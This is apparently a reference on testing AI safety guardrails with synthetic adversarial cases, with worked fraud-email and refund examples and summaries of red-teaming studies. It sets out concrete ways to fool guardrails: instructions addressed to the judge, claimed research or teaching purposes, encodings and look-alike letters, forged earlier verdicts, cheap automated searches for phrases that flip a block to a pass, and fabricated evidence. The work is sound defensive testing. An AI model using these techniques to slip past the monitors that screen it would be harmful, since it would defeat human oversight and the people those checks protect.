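# Testing AI safety guardrails with synthetic adversarial inputs

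## What a guardrail decides and what it means to fool one

A guardrail is a component of an AI system that decides whether to let a message, document or proposed action pass, block it, or send it to a person. It is separate from the model that does the work. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a language model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them. Developers put guardrails in front of chatbots to screen requests, behind them to screen answers, and between an AI agent and its tools, where a wrong decision can let the agent send a payment or delete a file by mistake.

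The running example is a company whose assistant reads emails from suppliers and can change records in the accounts system. A guardrail screens each email before the assistant acts on it. One email asks the company to pay a supplier's invoices into a new bank account. Suppliers do change banks, so the request may be honest, but such requests are also a common form of fraud.

### Three common designs

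A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a label or a score. Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning one of its own language models, sorts prompts and answers into safety categories. When the classifier is itself a language model, developers can still get a score from it. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local languages, uses the probability of the first token the model produces. The weakness of this design is that it can miss attacks its categories don't cover. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight guardrail systems on the same inputs. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 30 of 100 tool results that carried planted instructions, while every general model in the test flagged at least 95. Llama Guard 3's categories describe harmful content, and an instruction hidden in a tool's output may not be harmful.

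The second design is a general language model with a prompt that sets out the policy and requests a verdict. In the example on the documentation page for OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the output includes whether the model flagged the conversation, a confidence of 0.85, and the developer's threshold of 0.7. The developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. But the model writes the confidence score as part of its answer, and such scores tend to be coarse. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), three models scored some 40,000 emails for phishing. A small trained classifier produced 1,176 distinct values, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10 (neither is a current model). Neither language model produced any value between 0.3 and 0.7, so a company that used one of them and sent emails scoring from 0.35 up to 0.70 to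 a reviewer would have sent none.

Typed decision models fall between a classifier and a prompted model. The developer writes the question and the permitted answers, much as in a prompt, but the model returns a probability for each answer instead of generating text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is a commercial example.

A fixed rule checks evidence and numbers before an action runs, with no model in the final decision. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) puts such rules in front of an airline booking agent. Each rule reads the proposed tool call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. For example, a rule can reject a cancellation that the fare does not permit. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) adds a check on documents. Its system accepts a piece of evidence only if it is of the required type and its trust score reaches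 a threshold. The score reflects factors such as authority, signature and contradictions. If a required item is missing, an action that would otherwise go ahead goes to a person instead. For the supplier email, such a rule might require a signed change form on file and an invoice total under some limit.

Fixed rules always give the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. When Reddy and colleagues audited their rules, one had been correct in all 161 of its rejections and another in only 5% of its rejections. They had also designed the software to let a call through whenever a rule crashed. Many deployments combine different guardrail designs. The sample code in *HASTE* (2026), a work on software that surrounds AI agents, uses fixed rules to reject clear violations, lets routine actions through, and sends ambiguous cases to a prompted model.

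### From message to routed action

The surrounding software assembles the guardrail's input from the text of the supplier email and whatever policy or question the guardrail needs. The guardrail then computes a score, here its probability that the email is harmful. The software compares the score with two thresholds, review at 0.35 or above and block at 0.70 or above. The routed action is what happens to the email as a result. With a score of 0.52, the email would go to a person in the accounts department for review. With 0.31 it would pass, and with 0.74 the software would block it.

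The two thresholds come from TypeSafe's published guardrail recipe, which Li and colleagues used for all their moderation tests. The full recipe has several questions and a separate severity score; the example uses only one score for readability.

Fooling the guardrail means getting it to produce the wrong routed action. If the sender adds a paragraph that lowers a fraudulent email's score from 0.52 to 0.31, the email passes and the attack has worked. If the paragraph lowers the score only to 0.40, the routed action stays the same and the attack has failed. Scores also change without an attack. When Li and colleagues repeatedly sent Jev identical inputs, its severity score changed on 75% of the repeats, while the routed action changed on 1%. A tester who counted every score change as an effect would have included many that no attack caused.

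A threshold also doesn't carry over from one guardrail to another. In the same study, Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, gave most of the planted instructions scores far below 0.5, with a median of 0.002. It would have caught none of them at the common threshold of 0.5, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for it from its scores on harmless cases.

### The two errors

A guardrail can let a harmful case pass (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose the company tests its guardrail with 100 adversarial emails and 1,000 harmless ones. The counts below are invented.

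| Score | Routed action | Adversarial emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.20 | pass | 8 | 820 |
| 0.20 to below 0.35 | pass | 12 | 100 |
| 0.35 to below 0.70 | review | 30 | 60 |
| 0.70 and above | block | 50 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of adversarial cases that the guardrail does not let pass, here (30 + 50) / 100, or 80%. The other 20 emails are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not let pass, here (60 + 20) / 1,000, or 8%. Both rates count an email sent to review as caught. If the company counted only blocked emails, the catch rate would be 50% and the false alarm rate 2%, so testers have to define "caught" before they see results.

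Machine-learning papers call the catch rate "recall" or the "true positive rate", and they call the false alarm rate the "false positive rate". *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) uses security terms for gates that can only allow or block. A fail-open error allows a prohibited action, and a fail-closed error blocks a permitted one. The paper never pools the two, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is occurring.

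Li and colleagues tested Jev and five prompted models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with no attack added. Under the recipe's thresholds, catch rates ranged from 79% to 89% and false alarm rates from 9% to 27%. Jev had the highest false alarm rate and tied for the lowest catch rate, though with 100 requests of each kind, the confidence intervals on the catch rates overlap.

Lowering the review threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 sends the 12 adversarial emails in the second row to review, which raises the catch rate to 92%. It also sends 100 more harmless emails to review, which raises the false alarm rate to 18%. If the threshold is instead raised to 0.70, nothing goes to review, and the catch rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2%. Lowering a threshold can only add cases to the group that the guardrail stops, so both rates rise or stay the same. Raising it does the reverse.

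The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks can be mild or severe, depending on how well the scores separate what should be blocked from what should be allowed. For Claude Sonnet 4, Bista and colleagues replaced an ordinary threshold with a stricter one that they had set on known legitimate emails. False alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the catch rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Azizi and colleagues found a much worse trade-off in a small typed model meant to block irreversible actions that the user had not approved. With the block threshold at 0.50, the model let through 68.7% of the prohibited actions that they tested under attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 cut that to 10.0% but raised the share of permitted actions blocked from 26.0% to 70.7%. At 0.30, the model blocked every action.

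A threshold of zero on the supplier emails would also give a catch rate of 100%, because it would flag all 100 adversarial emails, along with all 1,000 harmless ones. Something similar happened when Azizi and colleagues used the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to screen for prompt injection (text intended to take over a model's instructions). The model missed 0.7% of attacks, the lowest miss rate in their comparison, but it also blocked every harmless message. Readers therefore learn very little from a catch rate reported without a false alarm rate.

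Improving either the catch rate or the false-alarm rate without worsening the other requires a better score. Bista and colleagues got one from GPT-4o by averaging three separate runs for each email. The number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and the catch rate rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%.

Choosing a threshold means weighing missed harmful prompts against wrongly refused harmless ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Bangla, refused prompts scoring 0.43 or higher in experiments and has a 0.35 setting for deployments that need to catch more. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), on trained guardrail classifiers, also reports two settings. One balances the two kinds of error, and the other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case, which guarantees that the classifier catches all the known cases but may still let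 new ones through.

The drawbacks of a threshold also depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 in 100 of the company's emails is adversarial. Out of 10,000 emails, the thresholds of 0.35 and 0.70 stop 80 attacks and 792 honest emails. The 8% false alarm rate looked tolerable in the test, but here it means that about ten in every eleven stopped emails are honest. Lowering the review threshold to 0.20 stops 12 more attacks and 990 more honest emails, and somebody has to read those.

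### Synthetic and adversarial cases

A synthetic case is one that somebody made, by hand or with a program, instead of collecting it from live traffic. An adversarial case is one meant to make the guardrail decide wrongly. A case can be one without being the other. OpenAI tested its jailbreak detector on 4,000 conversations, half of which were harmless synthetic ones included to measure false alarms. Bista and colleagues used phishing emails that real criminals had sent to decoy addresses, so those cases were adversarial but not synthetic. The tests in this reference mostly need cases that are both, plus harmless ones for comparison.

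Testers make synthetic attacks partly because real ones are rare and successful ones are easy to overlook. In the airline tests of Reddy and colleagues, 78% of the observed failures left a wrong record in the database and raised no error. A company that waits for live attacks will mostly learn about the ones its guardrail stopped. With synthetic cases, the tester also knows the right answer in advance. Azizi and colleagues generated each of their proposed actions from six attributes, such as where the data was going and whether the user had approved, and computed the correct decision from those attributes, so no annotator could mislabel one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues produced 60,000 cases with known answers in a similar way, more than any security team could collect and label. A tester who makes the cases can also change one thing at a time. If the routed action then changes too, and the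 guardrail gives stable answers on repeats, the cause is fairly clear.

Azizi and colleagues point out that a simple coded rule solves their synthetic suite perfectly, because the text of each case states the facts that decide it, which real emails seldom do. Collected data has its own quirks. In the public email collections that Bista and colleagues combined, a basic text classifier could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time.

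Attacks that use fabricated evidence target the information a guardrail relies on. Evidence for a claim or action is fabricated if it does not exist or its contents are misrepresented, whether an attacker forged it or a model invented it. The supplier email might cite an approval that the finance director never gave. That citation may lower the score from a classifier or prompted model, and a forged change form may satisfy a fixed rule meant to stop the fraud. Li and colleagues added a forged verdict, supposedly from an earlier moderation check, to phishing emails that Jev had flagged, and 24% of them then passed. When Jev screened harmful requests instead, the same kind of forgery got none of them through.

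Near-threshold cases test the guardrail where its decision changes. Their scores lie within a stated distance of a threshold of the system under test. With a distance of 0.05, an email that scores 0.33 is near the company's review threshold and one that scores 0.10 is not, though both pass. A small increase in score would send the first to review. In Azizi and colleagues' jailbreak tests, an attack reversed 55% of the correct block decisions closest to the threshold and none of those furthest from it. A near-threshold email need not be deceptive. An honest supplier's clumsily written email can score 0.36 and wait two days for a reviewer.

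## Choosing and writing the adversarial cases

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, wants and can change, which determines which cases belong in a test. In the supplier example, a fraudster outside the company writes the email's subject line, body and attachments, but can't edit the accounts records, the guardrail's question or the two thresholds. If a case changes any of those three, it tests a different threat, such as a dishonest employee.

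Li and colleagues set similar limits on the attacker, who controls only part of what the guardrail reads, such as a user's message, a web page, an email or the output of a tool. They leave out stolen model weights, attacks on servers and hijacked accounts. In a side experiment, they tested whether position matters by putting an attacker's sentence into the developer's own instructions. At most 7% of blocked requests got past any system, but the same sentence had barely worked in its usual place, so the test was inconclusive. To compare two positions, a tester needs an attack that already works in one of them.

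The study separates three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the routed action. At the middle level, the attacker also knows the guardrail's questions. The researchers treat this as the realistic default because TypeSafe publishes its recipe. At the highest, the attacker buys access to the same product and tries variations in private. This costs little. An automated search of 50 requests against Jev took about 200 seconds and five US cents.

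Hiding a guardrail's scores from the attacker doesn't seem to help much. The search adds phrases to a blocked request one at a time and keeps those that move the guardrail towards a pass. It succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with access to Jev's probabilities and on 4 of 50 with only the routed action. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 and 14 respectively. These samples are too small to establish a difference in either direction, but they give a tester no reason to treat an attacker who can't see scores as harmless.

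### Four goals

An attack can succeed in several ways, and each needs different starting cases. Li and colleagues define four attack goals, which the table applies to the supplier emails.

| Goal | What the fraudster wants | Cases to start from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A fraudulent email passes | Harmful emails that the guardrail catches without the attack | The routed action becomes pass |
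| Misrouting | The assistant takes an action the fraudster picked, such as changing the bank details | Emails for which the guardrail picks the right action | The guardrail picks the fraudster's action |
| Confident escape | A fraudulent email gets milder treatment, and no low-confidence warning sends it to a person | Harmful emails that the guardrail catches without the attack | The routed action becomes less strict while confidence stays high |
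| Flooding | Honest emails fill the review queue | Honest emails that pass | The routed action becomes review or block |

The researchers set the threshold for a confident escape at a confidence of 0.7. They also count a case that drops only from block to review, because it is no longer blocked automatically and nothing marks it as doubtful.

Misrouting is possible only when the guardrail chooses among actions. In the misrouting test, no system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, but planted instructions raised Jev's average probability for that action by 0.064, far more than for any prompted model. Counting changed actions and measuring shifts in probability led to different conclusions about which system was safest, so a tester should choose one measure before seeing results.

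Flooding gets less attention than evasion, although it takes little effort. Li and colleagues added one sentence to harmless requests, saying that the wording might sound alarming but the request was legitimate. The false alarm rates of the three GLM models (general models from the Chinese developer Z.ai) rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The rates for Jev and the two GPT models changed no more than they do between repeated runs of the same request.

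Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, obtained much larger effects with images. Their attacker makes small changes to photographs of everyday scenes and posts them online, where other people download them and attach them to ordinary requests. The researchers tested four guardrails that read images and text together. With the larger of two alteration sizes, the guardrails flagged between 76% and 86% of the altered photographs, even when paired with requests the attacker had not seen, but almost none of the originals. Compressing or blurring the images beforehand weakened the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision but left its success rate above 60%.

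The attack requires full access to the target model's weights, which greatly limits its practical use. Images made for one guardrail fooled another less than 4% of the time. A company that runs an open-weight guardrail therefore has more reason to test for this attack than one that rents a closed model.

The researchers also replaced any request that set off a guardrail when paired with the unaltered photograph. This step is worth copying because without it, they would have attributed ordinary false alarms to the attack.

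### One payload for every system

A comparison between guardrails is only fair if each of them faces the same attack. Li and colleagues put Jev, five prompted general models and the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 through four tasks, all with public data:

- screening requests to a chatbot
- spotting instructions planted in the output of a tool
- choosing between the user's task and the attacker's action
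- detecting phishing emails

The first three tasks have a clear rule for checking whether the text matches a listed hazard or instruction. Phishing has no such rule, so the guardrail must weigh sender, links, urgency and tone together. The researchers included phishing to see whether findings from the other tasks carry over. Some didn't; for example, forged verdicts worked on phishing emails but failed on harmful requests.

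For each condition, the researchers drew 100 cases and sent the same 100 to every system that could do the task. An attack turned each case into one payload, which every system received in its own input format. Jev received the text unchanged. The prompted models received it between markers, after a system prompt that restated Jev's questions. The same thresholds applied to every system except Prompt Guard 2, which had its own. The two classifiers return a single label, so they were used only for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. In total, the researchers made 64,478 calls, using fifty attack variants from thirteen families.

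Even with identical payloads, the choice of attacks can favour one system. The phrases in the automated search came mostly from attacks that already worked on prompted models, so the search was better suited to attacking those models than to attacking Jev, as the researchers acknowledge. They also added five of the thirteen attack families after a first look at the results, to build on the attacks that had worked. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but testers who do it should report which families were added later, because attacks picked for their success will make a guardrail look worse than a set fixed in advance would.

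### What each family changes

*Instructions addressed to the judge.* The attacker adds text telling the guardrail what to answer, or a fake official notice addressed to it. If the input gets through, that suggests the guardrail follows instructions in text it is supposed to assess. On chatbot requests, neither this family nor the next got more than 6% of blocked requests past any system. These cases are still worth including as a minimum standard because they take no skill to write.

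In a *claimed purpose* case, the sender gives a reason for the request, such as research, fiction or teaching. If the case gets through, the guardrail is giving weight to a claim it can't check. Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged when a single added sentence presented the email as a training example. With similar wording, Prompt Guard 2 went from flagging about two-thirds of planted instructions to flagging all of them. The researchers attribute this to its training, saying that a model trained to spot injections treats a remark about the input as a sign of an injection. Testers therefore can't assume that an attack affects every guardrail the same way.

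*Lowering the apparent harm* keeps the harmful request but adds a sentence that makes compliance sound harmless, for instance by asking for generalities or calling the matter a thought experiment. This shows whether the guardrail scores the request inside the message or the answer the message asks for. Only one of four versions worked, and it raised a labelling problem discussed below.

Some guardrails answer several questions about one message, and these answers can interfere with each other. To test for this, the tester writes a message that denies one hazard and measures how much the answers to the other questions change. A large change means the questions are not independent checks. Jev's answers changed by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, while those of two of the GLM models changed by up to 0.2.

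*Changed language or encoding.* The attacker translates the request, swaps letters for digits or for look-alikes from another alphabet, puts invisible spaces between characters, or encodes the whole text. If the altered request gets through, that suggests the guardrail recognises familiar wording better than meaning. Translating blocked requests into Chinese got 8% to 14% of them past each of the six systems tested. Jev did worst on digit swaps and encoding, letting through 9% and 10%, but was the only system to block every request with look-alike letters, so testing one kind of change is no substitute for testing the others.

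*Harmless padding* surrounds the request with innocent text to test whether the guardrail still detects a small harmful part. In this study, the padding ran from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and got at most 5% of requests past any system. But nearly all the requests scored far above the threshold without padding, so the test doesn't show how padding affects requests closer to it.

Four of the remaining seven families use forged status fields or forged earlier verdicts to test whether the guardrail relies on records the attacker wrote. The other three are adaptive attacks, which use the search described above to change the request after each answer.

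### Harmless documents that change the verdict

Padding can also come from the assistant itself. Many assistants look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents change a guardrail's judgments. It used 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. Five guardrails judged each query twice, once alone and once with the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, and two were open-weight OpenAI models with a guardrail prompt.

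The passages left the harmful query unchanged, so the right verdict stayed the same. The guardrails' verdicts nevertheless changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% for the steadiest guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. (The researchers call the 10.9% a flip rate, a name that other studies use for changes on an exact repeat.)

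The researchers then had eight language models answer the queries and had the guardrails judge each answer with and without the passages in context. The verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases. The answers had no existing labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and using up to ten added little. Randomly chosen passages changed verdicts too. On 1,569 harmless queries, verdicts changed in about 14% of cases, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. So the passages mostly push the guardrails towards "safe", whatever the query. A tester would therefore report damage from harmful queries alone and an improvement from harmless queries alone.

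This seems to conflict with the weak effect of padding in the study by Li and colleagues, but the difference may be partly due to the guardrails. The two general models in the RAG study changed their verdicts less often than any version of Llama Guard when screening harmful queries, and Li and colleagues tried long padding only on Jev and general models. However, when the guardrails in the RAG study judged answers, the smaller general model changed its verdicts more often than any other guardrail.

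An instruction to ignore the passages reduced the changes for three of the five guardrails when they screened queries, but for four of the five it increased the share of changes for the worse. A company that gives its guardrail whole email threads or attachments should therefore test it with messages surrounded by the ordinary text it will receive in use, such as price lists and delivery terms.

### Writing the cases

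Writing adversarial cases starts with a written description of the threat and its limits. Suppose the accounts department confirms every new bank account by phoning the supplier on the number it has on file. The description might say that a harmful email requests a change of account and asks staff to skip the call. An email that only requests the change, or only complains about the delay, doesn't count. The guardrail fails if it lets a harmful email pass. Limits this explicit let a labeller decide from the text, without guessing whether the sender is honest.

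Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, prepares an evidence package each time a new threat gets past its production guardrail (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). The package contains a description of the threat, a boundary, a criterion for success and at least 30 real examples. The company's defensive security team confirms it before generation starts. The package on gambling covers betting advice, help with cheating and encouragement to gamble. It excludes research, regulation and prevention, because the criterion is whether a text advances gambling, not whether it uses gambling vocabulary. People spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing the package.

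Sangfor uses the generated cases to train its guardrail, which it tests mostly on live traffic, but the same steps also work for writing test cases.

Testers next need seed cases, which are plain examples with known labels. Sangfor keeps more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. For a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, a language model derives rewriting rules from the 30 or more examples of that disguise and applies them to seeds from ten categories of harm. The range of categories matters because if every disguised case concerned the same crime, testers couldn't tell whether a guardrail had recognised the disguise or the crime.

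Each attack should then change one thing. The supplier test could build four emails from one seed:

| | Without the added sentence | With a sentence calling the email a staff exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Asks staff to skip the phone call | harmful, clean | harmful, attacked |
| Asks staff to make the phone call | harmless, clean | harmless, attacked |

Comparing across a row isolates the effect of the added sentence, and comparing down a column isolates the effect of the harm.

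When an attack combines two changes, testing each one separately can keep a developer from spending time defending against a change that has little effect. Li and colleagues' most successful attack on chatbot requests asked for a general explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing, and said that the explanation was for a teaching slide. With this attack, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had previously blocked. It also let through 56% when the attack only asked for an explanation, but 6% when the attack only gave the teaching purpose. On GLM-5.3, adding the teaching purpose to the request for an explanation lowered the success rate from 53% to 26%. Jev let nothing through with either part alone and 9% with both.

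Every harmful case also needs a harmless look-alike, one with the same topic and form but without the harm. Before the update, Sangfor's guardrail caught 97% of harmful requests written as role play, but it also stopped 67% of the harmless ones because it was mostly reacting to the role play. Ordinary harmless traffic about other subjects might not have exposed this problem. For a new category of harm, Sangfor therefore makes every harmless case a look-alike on the same topic.

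At least two people should label the finished cases separately, using the written description and without seeing the guardrail's verdict or the writer's intended label. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because even two people who were guessing would often agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. If two labellers each mark half of 200 emails as harmful and agree on 180, they agree 90% of the time, while chance alone would give 50%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A third person can decide the 20 disputed emails. If the disputes cluster around one type of case, the description probably needs a clearer boundary there.

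Sangfor has a model check the labels, using a prompt built from each evidence package. One version of the prompt has the model look for permitted exceptions in cases labelled harmful, and the other has it look for disguised harm in cases labelled harmless. This is a useful first pass over thousands of cases, but in a test it shouldn't replace human checkers, because the model may miss some of the same problems as the guardrail.

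Finally, the tester removes duplicates and sets aside a portion of the cases. Public test sets overlap, and She et al. dropped 75 duplicates when they merged seven of them. Variants of one seed aren't exact duplicates, but they are similar enough that they should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise a developer could tune the guardrail on one version of an email and then score well on another. The tester keeps the set-aside cases unseen until the final measurement.

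A stricter check uses cases from a different source. Ming and colleagues tested the final guardrail on Sangfor's own traffic and on published versions of the three disguises it was trained on. Its F1 score, a single figure that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 1 to 5 points lower on the published versions. This suggests the guardrail had learned the disguises themselves and not only Sangfor's examples of them.

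### How a set goes wrong

A rewrite can remove the harm from a case and make its label wrong. While making the fraudulent supplier email more polite, a language model might change "there is no need to phone" to an invitation to phone. The email would no longer discourage the recipient from checking, so a guardrail would be right to pass it, but the test would record a miss. Ming and colleagues found that too much literary framing could make a request lose its original intent. They use that framing sparingly and discard any rewrite that a reader could reasonably take for a discussion of history or literature.

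The teaching-slide attack is harder to judge. The attacker asks only why someone might do something harmful, and Li and colleagues concede that answering would do little damage, so letting the message through isn't necessarily a mistake. That depends on what the assistant then writes, which they didn't measure. The 56% is therefore the share of messages that got through, and the share that led to harm could be much smaller. Labellers should judge the final text, after the attack has been applied, rather than reuse the seed's label. For cases like this one, they may also need to see the assistant's answer.

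A generator can also give its outputs a recognisable style. If every synthetic fraud email has perfect grammar and the same greeting, a guardrail can catch them all for reasons that won't apply to real fraud. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem, developed for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. One model writes queries from a written definition of the guardrail and a sample of real queries. A second model receives one real query and one synthetic query, identifies which is which and generates an explanation. The method then uses that explanation to improve the first model's prompt.

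The second model was supposed to judge only realism, but when the researchers let its prompt evolve as well, it began sorting safe queries from harmful ones. This was easy because every synthetic query was harmful and every real one was harmless. A test set with the same imbalance can't show whether a guardrail detects harm or machine-written text. Having the same generator write both the harmful cases and their harmless look-alikes helps. Lakara and colleagues went further and used only real queries labelled by people in their final tests, 581 for one application and 200 for the other.

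The last problem is that language models often refuse to write, translate or process harmful text. The refused cases are rarely a random sample, so losing them can skew the measured catch rate, and this is easy to miss because the results don't show it. Suppose a guardrail catches 38 of 40 blatant fraud emails and 42 of 60 subtle ones, for a catch rate of 80%. If the model translating the emails refuses the 40 blatant ones, the catch rate on the rest is 70%, though the guardrail hasn't changed.

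Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when the model translating their requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them in the first run. The attack success rate in that run was 8% for Jev and 23% to 38% for the prompted models. They retried the refused requests with a stricter prompt and other models until they had all 100 translations. On the full set, the gap disappeared, and every system's rate was between 8% and 14%. In the phishing test, a content filter at the service that relayed their calls also refused three calls about a single email.

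Sangfor spreads generation over three language models, partly because a single one refuses too often. Its system still failed twice on an attack in a less widely used language, which the generating models wrote poorly, and people had to take over. As a basic safeguard, testers should count the cases at every step, from seeds to final verdicts, and read a sample of the outputs to check for refusals where there should be emails. If one system never returns a verdict on a case, testers should exclude that case for all systems and report how many were excluded.

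## Building cases on fabricated evidence

Evidence can be faulty in five ways: the source doesn't exist, it doesn't support the claim, it is out of date, its issuer had no authority, or another source contradicts it. Each fault needs its own check, so a test that mixes them can show that a guardrail failed but not which check failed.

### One refund request, five faults

A customer asks a shop to refund a kettle bought 45 days ago. The shop normally gives refunds for 30 days, but the customer claims that Notice 10 extends the limit to 60. The shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, and a guardrail screens each one first. In the version with genuine evidence, the shop's files contain Notice 10, the returns department issued it, it was in force on the day of purchase, and it extends the limit to 60 days. The guardrail should therefore allow the refund.

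To make the five faulty versions, the tester leaves the customer's message alone and changes the files.

| Fault | What the shop's files contain | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No such source | No Notice 10 | Existence: look up the cited document |
| No support | A Notice 10 that offers an exchange within 60 days, not a refund | Support: compare the document's text with the claim |
| Out of date | A Notice 10 that expired before the customer bought the kettle | Date: compare the notice's dates with the date of purchase |
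| No authority | A "Notice 10" that another customer posted on the shop's forum | Origin: look up who issued the document |
| Contradiction | The genuine Notice 10, plus an equally current notice that keeps the limit for kettles at 30 days | Contradiction: search for other documents on the same subject |

None of the five refunds should go through automatically. The one with conflicting notices should go to a person, because the files don't show which notice applies.

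The customer's message is the same in all six versions, so a guardrail that reads only the message will pass all six or stop all six, apart from random variation between runs. It's therefore worth checking that the guardrail has access to the files before testing for fabricated evidence.

Some checks are harder to build than others. The existence, date and origin checks are mostly lookups, which a fixed rule can do if the shop keeps good records. Checking support requires reading the notice and working out what it permits, so developers usually use a language model. Checking for contradictions requires finding a document that nobody cited, and the check will miss any document that its search doesn't return.

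Each case should change only one thing. If a forum post also carried an old date, the date check could stop it, leaving the source check untested. Logging which check stopped each case also helps, because a guardrail that stops an expired notice only because it misread the text may well pass the next one.

A separate test case should cover the quantity of evidence. The customer could attach ten forum posts that all mention 60 days. A guardrail that adds up the support for a claim might accept them, although none has any authority. The evidence gate of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues avoids this because it gives no weight to documents of the wrong type, however many there are.

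### Removing a check to see what it does

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also matched attacks to checks. For example, stale documents tested the date check, and policy-like wording in a low-authority document tested the origin check. They then removed one control at a time and reran the cases. With every control in place, the gate allowed none of the attacked actions that it should have stopped. It allowed 57% of them with all evidence checks removed, and 0.7% with only the contradiction check removed.

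The 0.7% may be small because other checks stopped most of the same cases, or because few cases depended on a contradiction, so it doesn't show that contradiction checks are unimportant. The contradicted version of the kettle request would test the contradiction check on its own, because it passes every other check. If removing the contradiction check doesn't change the result on a case like that, the check wasn't working.

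The perfect score with all controls in place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the program that labelled the synthetic cases applied the same principles as the gate, so the two were likely to agree. The researchers also tested the gate on 150 scenarios that two people had labelled independently. The gate again allowed nothing it should have stopped, but it sent for review 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed.

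### Two adversaries in a clinical-records test

*BeTaL-GBI* (Spivey and Huang, 2026) tested a gate for changes that an AI system proposes to clinical records. The gate compares each proposal with a set of trusted records and applies 16 rules on matters such as the patient's identity, the source of the evidence and the dates when it is valid. All the records were synthetic.

An earlier version of the test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The gate rejected all 768 of its outputs, 369 because the software couldn't parse them and 399 because they broke the required format. No bad proposal got through, but no output reached the evidence checks, so a gate that refused everything would have produced the same result.

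For the new test, Spivey and Huang therefore wrote two adversaries whose proposals were always in the right format, and ran each on 512 tasks.

The "confident hallucinator" cites valid references, states a confidence of 0.97 and always proposes admission, even when the records don't permit it. Of its proposals, 221 should not have been admitted, and the gate silently accepted none of them. The gate did admit 98 of its proposals, so it wasn't refusing everything.

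The "evidence forger" proposes the action that the trusted records call for, but cites a piece of evidence that doesn't exist and a source record that the gate has no trace of. The gate admitted none of the forger's 512 proposals.

The two adversaries test different checks. The hallucinator cites real records that don't justify its action. In the kettle example, it cites a real notice that doesn't permit a refund. A gate that only looked up references would accept this proposal, so the gate has to check whether the records justify the action. The forger proposes a justified refund but cites a notice that isn't on file, which only a check on the references can catch.

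The forger combines missing evidence with an unknown source record, so its 512 refusals don't show whether the gate would have caught either fault alone. A tester copying the design should split it into two adversaries, one with each fault.

Spivey and Huang wrote a probe for each of the 16 rules. As controls, they ran such probes against weakened policies that lacked some of the rules. One weakened policy admitted a record that relied on an unsigned set of medical terms. Another lacked the rules for ambiguous or unidentifiable patients and failed the matching probes. If the weakened policies had done as well as the full one, the probes could not have shown whether the missing rules mattered. The researchers also confirmed that the full policy admitted a clean record.

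Spivey and Huang also checked whether the gate was using the reference answers, a control that takes little enough work to include in any synthetic test. These answers are usually stored in the same files as the cases, and a guardrail that can read them will appear to perform very well. When Spivey and Huang shuffled the 512 answers and ran the gate again, all 512 verdicts stayed the same, so the gate wasn't using the answers.

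They also planted severe faults, such as an expired date or missing evidence, in 116 records. The gate caught all 116 and stopped none of the 99 records they had deliberately left clean. Under a broader definition of clean, it wrongly stopped 5 of 117 records (4.3%), slightly above their 4% target. A planted fault can change the right answer, so the original labels no longer applied to all of the altered records. The gate's output matched the label on all 396 records without a planted fault.

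Both adversaries are fixed programs, not language models, and they don't change their approach after a refusal. The forger uses the same trick every time, so its 512 refusals are closer to one result than to 512 independent ones. Spivey and Huang were also testing their own system. Their results show that the reference and action checks work on the faults they were built for, which a tester should confirm before trying anything subtler.

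### Forged verdicts

An attacker can also forge the result of an earlier check. The customer might write in the refund request that the fraud team has already cleared it. This is a fault of origin, because the statement comes from the customer, not the fraud team.

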